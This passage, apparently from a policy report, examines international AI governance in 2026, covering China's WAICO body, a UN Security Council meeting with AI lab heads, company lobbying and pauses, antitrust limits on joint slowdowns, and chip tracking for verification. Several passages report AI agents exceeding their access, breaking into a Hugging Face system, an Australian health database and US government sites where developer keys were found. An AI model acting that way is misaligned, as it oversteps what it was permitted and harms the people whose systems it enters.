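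Chinese companies have made safety promises similar to those of their American competitors. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Meta, Microsoft and xAI also signed, and Nvidia joined later. Signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed commitments on safety teams, testing and transparency that a Chinese industry association had organised. Both sets of commitments are voluntary, and neither gives outsiders a way to verify compliance.

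The companies' statements on openness have been much like Meta's in 2024. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that a closed model gives its owner only a temporary advantage, and that his company would stay open. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that he wanted its Qwen models to become the Android of AI, a free system that others build products on. Giving models away also makes commercial sense for companies that American chip controls have left short of computing power, because customers can run the models on their own machines.

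These developers would have little reason to trust an American inspector. The US government put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Kahn reports that many people suspected distillation or access to banned chips. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government would investigate whether Chinese companies were stealing American technology. Inspecting how Moonshot trained its model might settle the question, but the company would be handing evidence to a government considering action against it. If distillation did reduce the compute needed for training, a compute threshold might miss such a model, but a capability threshold would catch it.

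The companies' freedom to publish their models depends on Beijing. Some observers had expected China to restrict exports of its most advanced models, until President Xi Jinping, in Shanghai that July, presented the country as a champion of open-source AI. China's ambassador urged the same approach at the Security Council in September, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

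The Chinese government's main international proposal is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it suggested in July 2025 and founded a year later. WAICO is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, with its own treaty. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the 29 founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Xinhua reported that by November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

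WAICO has a closer relationship with the UN than any American company's proposal, but the UN does not run it. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the signing. At the conference the next day, he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Any state may apply to join, and the members decide on applications. In these respects, WAICO resembles the IAEA more than Altman's forum or Amodei's coalition does.

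WAICO does not have powers like the IAEA's. According to an article-by-article analysis of the agreement by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the organisation is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, build up skills, coordinate national strategies and technical standards, encourage open-source development and support the UN's work. It covers only civilian AI. Its listed functions include no inspections, no duty to report a training run and no threshold above which a model needs approval. WAICO therefore offers something like the IAEA's technical assistance without the safeguards that states accept in return. Iran, which will not let nuclear inspectors into most of its facilities, signed without having to accept comparable safeguards.

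WAICO's decision-making body is a Council of all its members. Two-thirds of them must be present, and they decide by consensus if they can, or otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those voting. With 38 members, the Council could meet with 26 and pass a decision with 18 votes, less than half the membership. The numbers could be much smaller at first because the agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. The IAEA's Statute needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from a list of five leading nuclear countries. WAICO's agreement has no such requirement for countries that build frontier models, and China is the only one of those countries that has signed it.

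WAICO collects annual contributions from its members and can earn revenue from joint projects. It can also accept money from corporations and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. Chinese developers could therefore help fund a body that recommends technical standards and introduces poorer countries to AI suppliers. This raises much the same conflict of interest as a standards body funded by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

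Magliveras thinks WAICO could still matter for regulation, because the UN has no plans for an AI treaty and might draw on rules WAICO had already written. That is possible but some way off, since WAICO's members have so far agreed mainly to cooperate. China's foreign ministry said in November that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and training for the global South. Most governments at the UN's Geneva dialogue had also made these their priority, but the American companies' plans offer them fairly little of either.

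## The Security Council meeting of September 2026 and the governments' replies

By the time world leaders met in New York in September 2026, China had founded its own AI organisation and OpenAI had published a plan for American-led standards. On 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Delangue told the UN Security Council what they wanted from governments. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, convened the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The Council had discussed AI several times since 2023, but according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable models, including the risk that people lose control of them.

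Countries mentioned AI in 128 of their 194 General Assembly speeches that week, up from five speeches four years earlier. On the day the Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. One of the men briefing the ministers was from OpenAI.

### What the speakers asked for

Altman asked for international AI standards, "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to share information about them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). These requests fit the plan for voluntary standards that OpenAI had published two days earlier, and governments could meet them all without a new organisation. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying that the most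 important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that governments accountable to their people should shape them. He also urged countries that "don't always like each other very much" to cooperate, as rivals had over earlier technologies.

Fast incident reporting has a good precedent in nuclear energy. After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public for almost three days, and a Swedish power station that had detected the fallout raised the first alarm abroad. Five months later governments adopted a convention that obliges a state to notify the IAEA and the countries at risk of any accident whose radiation could cross a border. It took effect the following month. In July 2026 Hugging Face was in much the same position as the Swedish power station, because it detected the attack before it knew whose model was responsible. Governments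 negotiated the nuclear convention quickly partly because it requires little of states. It does not provide for inspections, and states can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models are capable of, and to "establish common standards" for testing and for the risks of misuse and loss of control, ABC News reports. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already partly meets the first request. It bans states from developing such weapons by any means and requires them to stop people on their territory from doing so. But it has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for verifying compliance that had taken years to negotiate. Amodei's request for verification is therefore more valuable than the request for a ban, and harder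 to get. Verifying what models can do is also a different task from verifying compliance with the convention, because testing whether a model can help design a pathogen does not require access to every laboratory that handles one.

Delangue argued for common monitoring standards and full disclosure of incidents. The fourth guest, Yoshua Bengio, went further than any of the executives and called for licensing of frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bengio co-chairs a UN scientific panel that is not allowed to prescribe policy, which made his request awkward. Unless he made clear that he was speaking for himself, he gave governments that distrust the panel a reason to call it political.

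Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, write that Altman and Amodei both wanted countries to set safeguards of some kind through the Council and make sure that no single company or country controlled AI's power. Press accounts do not report that Altman, Amodei or Delangue asked for a UN agency, a treaty or a Council resolution. The Council receives the IAEA's reports of serious violations, but Altman apparently did not repeat his February remark about an IAEA for AI at the meeting.

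Amodei also said Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe, and Altman said OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. Each company would judge for itself when to slow down, although Amodei added that the risks were "bigger than any one company".

### What the Council could do in law

The UN Charter gives the Council the main responsibility for international peace and security, as the United Nations noted when preparing for the Council's 2025 debate on AI. If the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can order measures that bind every UN member, including sanctions and, as a last resort, military force. France argued that AI was the Council's business because it makes expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, and this expertise can be used for peaceful or harmful purposes.

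The Council can impose obligations on every state without waiting for a particular country to do something wrong. In 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass and enforce laws that stop private groups from obtaining nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. No state had to ratify it. A similar resolution on AI could require every government to make its frontier developers test their models and report incidents. National laws would then bind the companies that build the models, which a treaty alone would not do. The Council can also create inspectorates, as it did for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons in 1991.

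There are good objections to using this power. In 2004 India and other countries complained that fifteen governments were making law for everyone else. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, has pointed out that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. The Council also depends on governments to carry out its resolutions. Resolution 1540 left each government to write its own laws, and many were slow to do so.

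The veto is a larger obstacle. A decision of this kind needs nine votes out of fifteen and no vote against from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France, so the United States and China can each block any order that would bind their own developers. Procedural decisions, such as what to put on the agenda, also need nine votes but cannot be vetoed, so it is much easier for the Council to hold a meeting about AI than to act on it.

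Governments can avoid the veto by negotiating a treaty through the General Assembly, but they cannot force other countries to join. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has signed it. An AI treaty without the United States and China would cover very little frontier development.

### Washington says no

President Trump said in his General Assembly speech on 22 September, before the companies spoke, that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. His reasons were that the country was ahead of China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

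Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took the same position in the Council. He said worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. He said the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits.

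While it lasts, this policy rules out an agency with authority over American laboratories. It may still allow what Altman asked for, because under OpenAI's plan each government would decide whether to adopt the standards. Amodei's request is harder to reconcile with the policy. Common tests could also be voluntary, but other governments would want a way to confirm the results, and any body that did this would begin to resemble the structure Kratsios had rejected.

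Beyond economic growth, the United States has reason to worry about being outvoted. If a UN body decided by majority, the country with most of the world's AI computing power would have one vote among 193, and most of the others would have no frontier developer of their own to protect. The IAEA's founders addressed a similar worry by reserving seats on its Board for countries advanced in nuclear technology. Kratsios objected to global governance as such and did not ask for an equivalent, which leaves other countries with no counteroffer to discuss.

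### China and Russia

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported the UN and attacked American-led coalitions. He warned against forming cliques in technology and forcing countries to take sides, and he accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". According to Xinhua, he added that exclusive groups would split technical standards, make systems incompatible and so endanger security. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, developing countries to have a stronger voice, and a global framework based on broad consensus to be set up soon. He also invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization.

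Fu's speech reads like a reply to OpenAI's plan for standards led by the United States, though he did not name the company. His point about incompatible standards is sound, but it also applies to China's organisation, which may write standards that American companies ignore. China also gives up little by supporting the UN while Washington opposes any agency. As reported, Fu did not offer to let outsiders inspect Chinese laboratories. A framework that needs broad consensus would give China an informal veto in addition to its formal one.

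Fu did have something in common with Altman. He called for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with AI's risks, and he wanted people to keep the final decision over military uses. Incident reporting would be an obvious place to start cooperating.

Russia's deputy ambassador accepted that people must control what AI does, but said that each state should set its own controls, Xinhua reports. He wanted international dialogue to be inclusive, based on consensus and conducted between governments. His position is close in substance to the American one.

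### Barrot's atom and Miliband's G20

Barrot wanted a role for the UN more clearly than any other minister from a permanent member. He said that AI's capabilities should advance no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged countries to write rules together within the UN and to set up a global mechanism to govern AI. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he also called for stronger *baozhang jiandu*, the usual Chinese term for IAEA safeguards, though he may have meant supervision in general.

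He compared AI with HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He said the world had to regulate AI, "just as with the atom back then", to get the best from it and avoid the worst. But atomic regulation came slowly, and a country could praise the system for decades without accepting its main obligations. Governments took eleven years after the first atomic bombs to agree on the IAEA's Statute. France, which helped found the agency, refused to join the NPT until 1992, as did China.

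Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said the technology leaders were right to tell governments "in stark terms" that they could not be left to prevent disaster alone. Britain will lead the G20, the group of the largest economies, in 2027. Miliband promised to make control of AI central to its discussions and to seek a single set of global standards for safe development.

The G20 has some advantages over the Security Council. It includes the United States, China and nearly every other country with a significant AI industry, along with the European Union and the African Union. It has also done similar work before, through the Financial Stability Board. But the G20 decides by consensus and cannot bind its members, so the United States could block or dilute a standard there almost as easily as in the Council. Most UN members would have no seat of their own, which is the complaint Fu and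 many poorer countries make about American plans. By early December 2026, Britain's presidency had not yet produced any standards.

### The call by twenty countries

The clearest request for an international institution that week came from governments rather than companies. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a statement that 22 leaders had signed. The signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission, with Finland's president and prime minister both signing. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text and lists these countries:

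- In Europe, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- In Asia and the Middle East, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- Elsewhere, Australia, Canada, Kenya and South Africa

The leaders wanted companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

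This is closer to the IAEA than anything the executives requested in the Council. It combines common standards with checks on whether developers meet them, and it is addressed to all UN members. But the word "explore" does not commit anyone to a negotiation, and the power to convene states is much weaker than the control over deployment that OpenAI proposed in 2023. The statement also lists mandatory testing among the things companies should do, although only a government can require a company's competitors to test their models.

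The original signatories included none of the Council's permanent members and only three of its ten elected members (Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia). A resolution needs nine votes. The signatories have some leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands has so far used its control over ASML's exports mainly to support American restrictions on China. Using it to make both the United States and China accept inspections would be a far bigger step, and the statement contains no such threat.

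Support grew slightly in the first day. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission as supporters on 22 September, and the statement remained open for other leaders to endorse.

### The American and Chinese talks on incidents

While the Council was discussing AI in New York, President Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit, according to *중국 대표 "AI의 더 나은 방향·더 선한 방향으로의 발전 촉구* (2026), a report by the Chinese state radio broadcaster CRI. Scott Bessent and He Lifeng had already discussed their dialogue on notifying each other of serious AI incidents. The Center on International Cooperation, writing in early October, listed "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" among the main developments of the week.

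American and Chinese officials had already held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement created a way for either government to check what the other was doing.

Notification would serve both countries' interests even without inspections. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American computers and might conclude that the US government had ordered it. A prompt warning from Washington could keep them from retaliating, if they believed it. For the same reason, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1971 to tell each other about accidents that could be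 mistaken for a nuclear attack.

The arrangement with China is weakest where it depends on companies to report incidents to their own governments. The White House cannot warn Beijing about an incident that a company has not reported, and OpenAI had reportedly kept quiet for weeks about the hijacked German website. A rule requiring American laboratories to report incidents immediately would make the arrangement more useful, and China would need an equivalent rule for its own developers.

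The talks also do not address most of the companies' agenda, because notifying a rival of an accident does not limit what either side builds. The hotline was apparently still unfinished at the end of November, when Amodei welcomed the White House's "steps" towards one. Still, the talks were the only effort that week to involve both governments whose consent a stronger agreement would need.

### Paris and Bridgetown

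France pursued the subject outside the Council. On 9 November, six governments and ten companies signed a declaration in Paris, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, all of which except France had also signed the September call. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral AI. Google, Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers, and the American, British and Chinese governments were not on the list published that day, though others could still join.

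Signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, building on the existing network of AI safety institutes. They would publish non-sensitive findings to a shared public repository in a standard format. A government could then compare models without testing them itself, though it would have to trust whoever ran the tests.

The signatories also promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This is a firmer promise than OpenAI made in its September plan, under which the standards would not be requirements for approval. How much firmer depends on the country, because a company has little to comply with where the authorities have set no binding standard. In the United States, testing before release was still voluntary. The arrangement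 resembles aviation regulation more than the IAEA because the signatories made national authorities the supervisors.

Two weeks later Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI's risks within a year and to set up independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. According to UN News, carried by allAfrica (2026), he asked states to begin discussions, so they had not yet started negotiating. He also called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind".

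A modest framework is possible within a year. The convention on nuclear accidents took five months, but the UN's convention on cybercrime took five years from the decision to negotiate until its adoption in December 2024. Rules on reporting incidents might fit Guterres' timetable, but independent oversight of American and Chinese laboratories almost certainly would not while the White House rejects global governance.

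The Bridgetown participants also wanted wider access to AI. Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries basic computing power, and the summit's final call to action urged governments and companies to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the September call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Combining the two aims makes political sense because poorer countries have more reason to support inspections of other people's laboratories if the same agreement gives them computing power, a bargain similar to the NPT's.

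The Council returned to technology the next day, in a debate on resolving conflicts. Fu, whose position had not changed since September, again called the UN the main channel for governing technology and warned against stretching the idea of national security to justify barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to press governments for the framework he wanted by November 2027.

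## How the companies' lobbying and conduct compare with their proposals

Some critics suspect that AI executives call for global rules because such rules will take years, and use the prospect of them to hold off national laws in the meantime. Others say the companies want rules that their competitors could not meet. Lobbying records and decisions about training offer some evidence of the executives' motives, especially where a rule or a delay would have been against the company's interests.

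### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) was published in June 2023, while Altman was calling for global regulation on his world tour. It describes records that Time magazine obtained from the European Commission. Three OpenAI employees had met Commission officials a year earlier, worried that the EU's planned AI Act would treat general-purpose AI as "high-risk", a category with strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight.

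In a seven-page paper sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself. OpenAI wanted lawmakers to drop an amendment on AI text and images that people could mistake for human work. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and exempted systems that only help people make decisions. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, said OpenAI "got what they asked for".

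The records show that OpenAI resisted binding rules on the kind of product it sold. They are weaker evidence that its proposed international agency was a delaying tactic, because the company sent its paper eight months before it proposed the agency. Perrigo also does not report that OpenAI offered officials a global body in place of the European law. The company was at least consistent, since in its 2023 post it also favored light treatment for the models that existed then.

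OpenAI had a good safety reason for one of its requests, that developers be able to update a system quickly to fix a danger without first waiting for a long official assessment. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, was unimpressed by the paper as a whole and summarised it as "trust us to self-regulate". Altman's threat to leave Europe was closer in time to the agency proposal. He made the threat in the same month but soon withdrew it.

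### State laws and wider frameworks

Evidence from California better supports the charge of delay. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed the state safety bill that Musk supported. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, but Congress was not close to passing a law to do so. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened it, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

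A year later OpenAI used an international framework as an argument against separate state rules. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, dated 11 August 2025, Lehane (2025) asked Governor Gavin Newsom to automatically treat some frontier developers as compliant with California's requirements. A developer would qualify by signing the EU's code of practice or making a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, and it had already committed to working with CAISI.

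The exemption would have been so broad that, among the leading American developers, California's rules might have applied in full only to Meta and perhaps xAI. Google, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed the code, and Lehane wanted California to exempt small developers too. A developer would have qualified just by signing, whether or not it kept its promises.

Lehane's argument about expertise was reasonable, since some tests need secret information that a state government does not have. He also wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if those laws burdened their American competitors. OpenAI had made a similar argument that March, when it asked the Trump administration for a copyright exemption for AI training and said China was "unlikely to respect" American or European intellectual property rules, according to Fortune (2025). If Chinese competition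 is a reason to relax rules at home, it is also a reason to want rules that China accepts. A company that makes only the first argument has an excuse to seek looser rules at home until a global agreement exists.

Newsom signed SB 53, a law on frontier models, the month after the letter. OpenAI now lists it among the state laws it has supported.

### Political spending

Greg Brockman, who co-wrote OpenAI's posts on an international agency and on capability limits, personally backs Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against state AI rules. The founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz back it too. The fund has pledged $5 million in Florida's race for governor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

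The money is Brockman's, so it does not prove company policy, and OpenAI was backing several state bills at the same time. A person can also sincerely prefer one national law to fifty different state laws. But if the fund succeeds before Congress acts, developers will face neither state laws nor a national one, and a donor as well informed as Brockman must know that. In February 2026, Anthropic gave the other side $20 million of company money through Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

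### Support for binding rules in 2026

By September 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress to pass mandatory rules before its session ended. Lehane wrote that the United States had to establish credible standards at home if it was to lead abroad, which suggests that OpenAI did not want global rules as a substitute for national ones. He also endorsed four California bills, which covered organisations that assess AI risks, standards for AI auditors, the protection of young people who use chatbots, and screening by companies that make synthetic DNA. OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and Lehane said it had changed its position because of a recent jump in AI's capabilities.

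OpenAI endorsed all four bills after they had passed the legislature and needed only Newsom's signature, so its support could no longer help them get through a difficult vote. The bills also required fairly little of OpenAI. The one on synthetic DNA puts its duties on other companies, and OpenAI was already working on protections for young users.

The Next Web makes a similar point about the federal proposals, noting that every item on OpenAI's list is something a well-funded laboratory already does. A law requiring these measures would therefore place little extra burden on OpenAI, though Lehane wanted to exempt start-ups.

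Two months after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked for a legal duty to notify the victims of such attacks, a request that would have been embarrassing for the company. A company trying only to write convenient rules would probably have left it out. But OpenAI was under pressure to explain the incident, and it may have expected Congress to impose such a duty anyway.

Anthropic has taken positions that are harder to explain by self-interest. When Amodei asked for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to "lock in its own dominance". Large companies that ask for regulation usually want protection from stricter state laws and from lawsuits in return, but Amodei rejected broad versions of both in November. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that compliance with AI legislation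 "should not protect AI companies from liability". OpenAI, by contrast, wanted federal rules in June that would override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic has lost nothing by Amodei's position so far, because Congress has not passed a law.

### Why a company might not go first

The companies' main reply to the charge of self-interest is that competition keeps any of them from slowing down alone. The employees who signed the summer's open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. A laboratory that stops by itself loses customers and staff to one that continues. On this view, a company can honestly want a rule that binds everyone and still race while no such rule exists.

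Competitive pressure explains why a company might release new models while calling for a slowdown. It is a much weaker explanation for why companies opposed state laws, because those laws would have applied to their American competitors too. Competition from China remains an argument, but it is weaker against requiring companies to test models or report incidents than against a long pause, because testing takes far less time.

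In November, Amodei wrote that his company, Anthropic, had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes does not, and that outsiders cannot always tell when circumstances left it no choice.

### New models, pauses and delays

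ABC News reports that Altman's and Amodei's companies both released new models in the week or so between their first calls to "pace the frontier" and their speeches at the Security Council on 23 September. The releases show that neither company treated its own call as a reason to hold back a finished product. They are weaker evidence of whether the companies were slowing down their research, because a company usually releases a model some time after training it. Amodei's September essay also did not ask companies to stop training.

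OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and announced the pause several days after it began. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the announcement came within hours of the company admitting that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. In one case the agents found developer keys for a Department of Education database, though they collected only public information. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

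This was OpenAI's second halt in three months. The first followed the Hugging Face break-in, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company was also moving resources to safety. The two halts show that OpenAI will accept some delay when something has gone wrong, but not whether it would slow down as a precaution or for much longer than eleven days.

OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to be open to a pause. On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that at a staff meeting Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with competitors. At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Less training can free chips for paying customers, so a pause would have cost OpenAI less than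 usual. But the shortage does not prove that Altman's safety worries were insincere, and OpenAI had disclosed serious incidents by then.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of precaution, because no incident prompted it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

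Using a model of AI progress, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can keep improving its methods and apply them when pretraining starts. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

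It predicts a larger effect from Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. If Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid automation, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, according to the model. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed for the law would delay it by about two months. One would expect a shorter voluntary wait from a company that fears falling behind, but Anthropic's is much shorter than the one it recommends.

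A delay can be expensive for a company even if it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. But Anthropic's investors do not seem to have been alarmed. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement. This is weak evidence, since other news may have moved the price, and investors may value a reputation for caution.

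### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Under American competition law, a company can slow its own AI development, but an agreement among rivals to slow down together may be a crime. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially strict with competitors who agree to fix prices or limit output, because customers then can't switch to a rival with a better offer.

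Suppose four companies each spend $20 billion a year on building better models. If one of them cuts its spending by a quarter, it saves $5 billion but may lose customers to the other three. If all four make the same cut, each saves $5 billion and customers have no better alternative. A joint slowdown could therefore raise the companies' profits even if they agreed to it purely for safety, so a judge would not accept their stated reason without question.

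An agreement to limit competition is not automatically lawful because it is meant to improve safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that competitors cannot justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because their race is dangerous would be making a very similar argument. Agreements on common testing methods or incident reports would be easier to defend, since courts often accept industry standards that help customers and leave companies free to compete.

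On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies made an illegal deal, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

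The plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement. Rivals can separately reach the same opinion, and say so in public, without agreeing to anything. OpenAI and Anthropic both released models in the following days, which may help their defence by suggesting that neither company felt bound to hold back.

The plaintiffs do not object to the companies lobbying for regulation or for an antitrust exemption. American law generally protects competitors who petition the government together, even if the rules they want would hurt other firms. The companies therefore have an innocent reason to ask for legislation, because lobbying together is legally much safer than slowing down together. But the law also protects companies that lobby for rules to keep competitors out, so the request alone is not enough to determine a company's motive.

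In his September essay, Amodei had already asked the government to mediate talks among the companies "or at least enable" them by issuing a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", Fortune reports. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin. Both can be right, because they were describing different steps. A company can admit outside evaluators or publish its test results without permission, but courts distrust agreements such as a shared limit on the pace of progress.

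A waiver might also protect the companies less than Amodei hoped. If it were only a Justice Department promise not to prosecute, customers could still sue, as these subscribers did. Full protection would generally require a law, and President Trump had rejected the calls for regulation.

The White House offered the companies a voluntary accord instead. On 29 September, six days after the Security Council meeting, Trump and six AI companies signed a document on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump was not offering binding rules, so the signatures do not show that the companies preferred a voluntary accord to them.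 Each company can carry out such measures by itself, so the accord raises fewer antitrust problems than a joint slowdown, but it does not assure any company that the others will slow down.

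## Whether AI development could be inspected as nuclear material is

Companies and governments would find it easier to slow AI development together if each could check that the others had done so. IAEA inspectors give states that kind of assurance by tracking uranium and plutonium. An AI inspectorate would need to track something else that its inspectors could count, find and keep from anyone who broke the rules.

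### What would take the place of plutonium

Advanced chips are the closest match to nuclear material. Each is a separate object with a serial number, so inspectors could count chips much more accurately than they can measure plutonium dissolved in acid. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are, but Epoch AI has matched only 15% of them to particular facilities, partly because it looked only for large ones.

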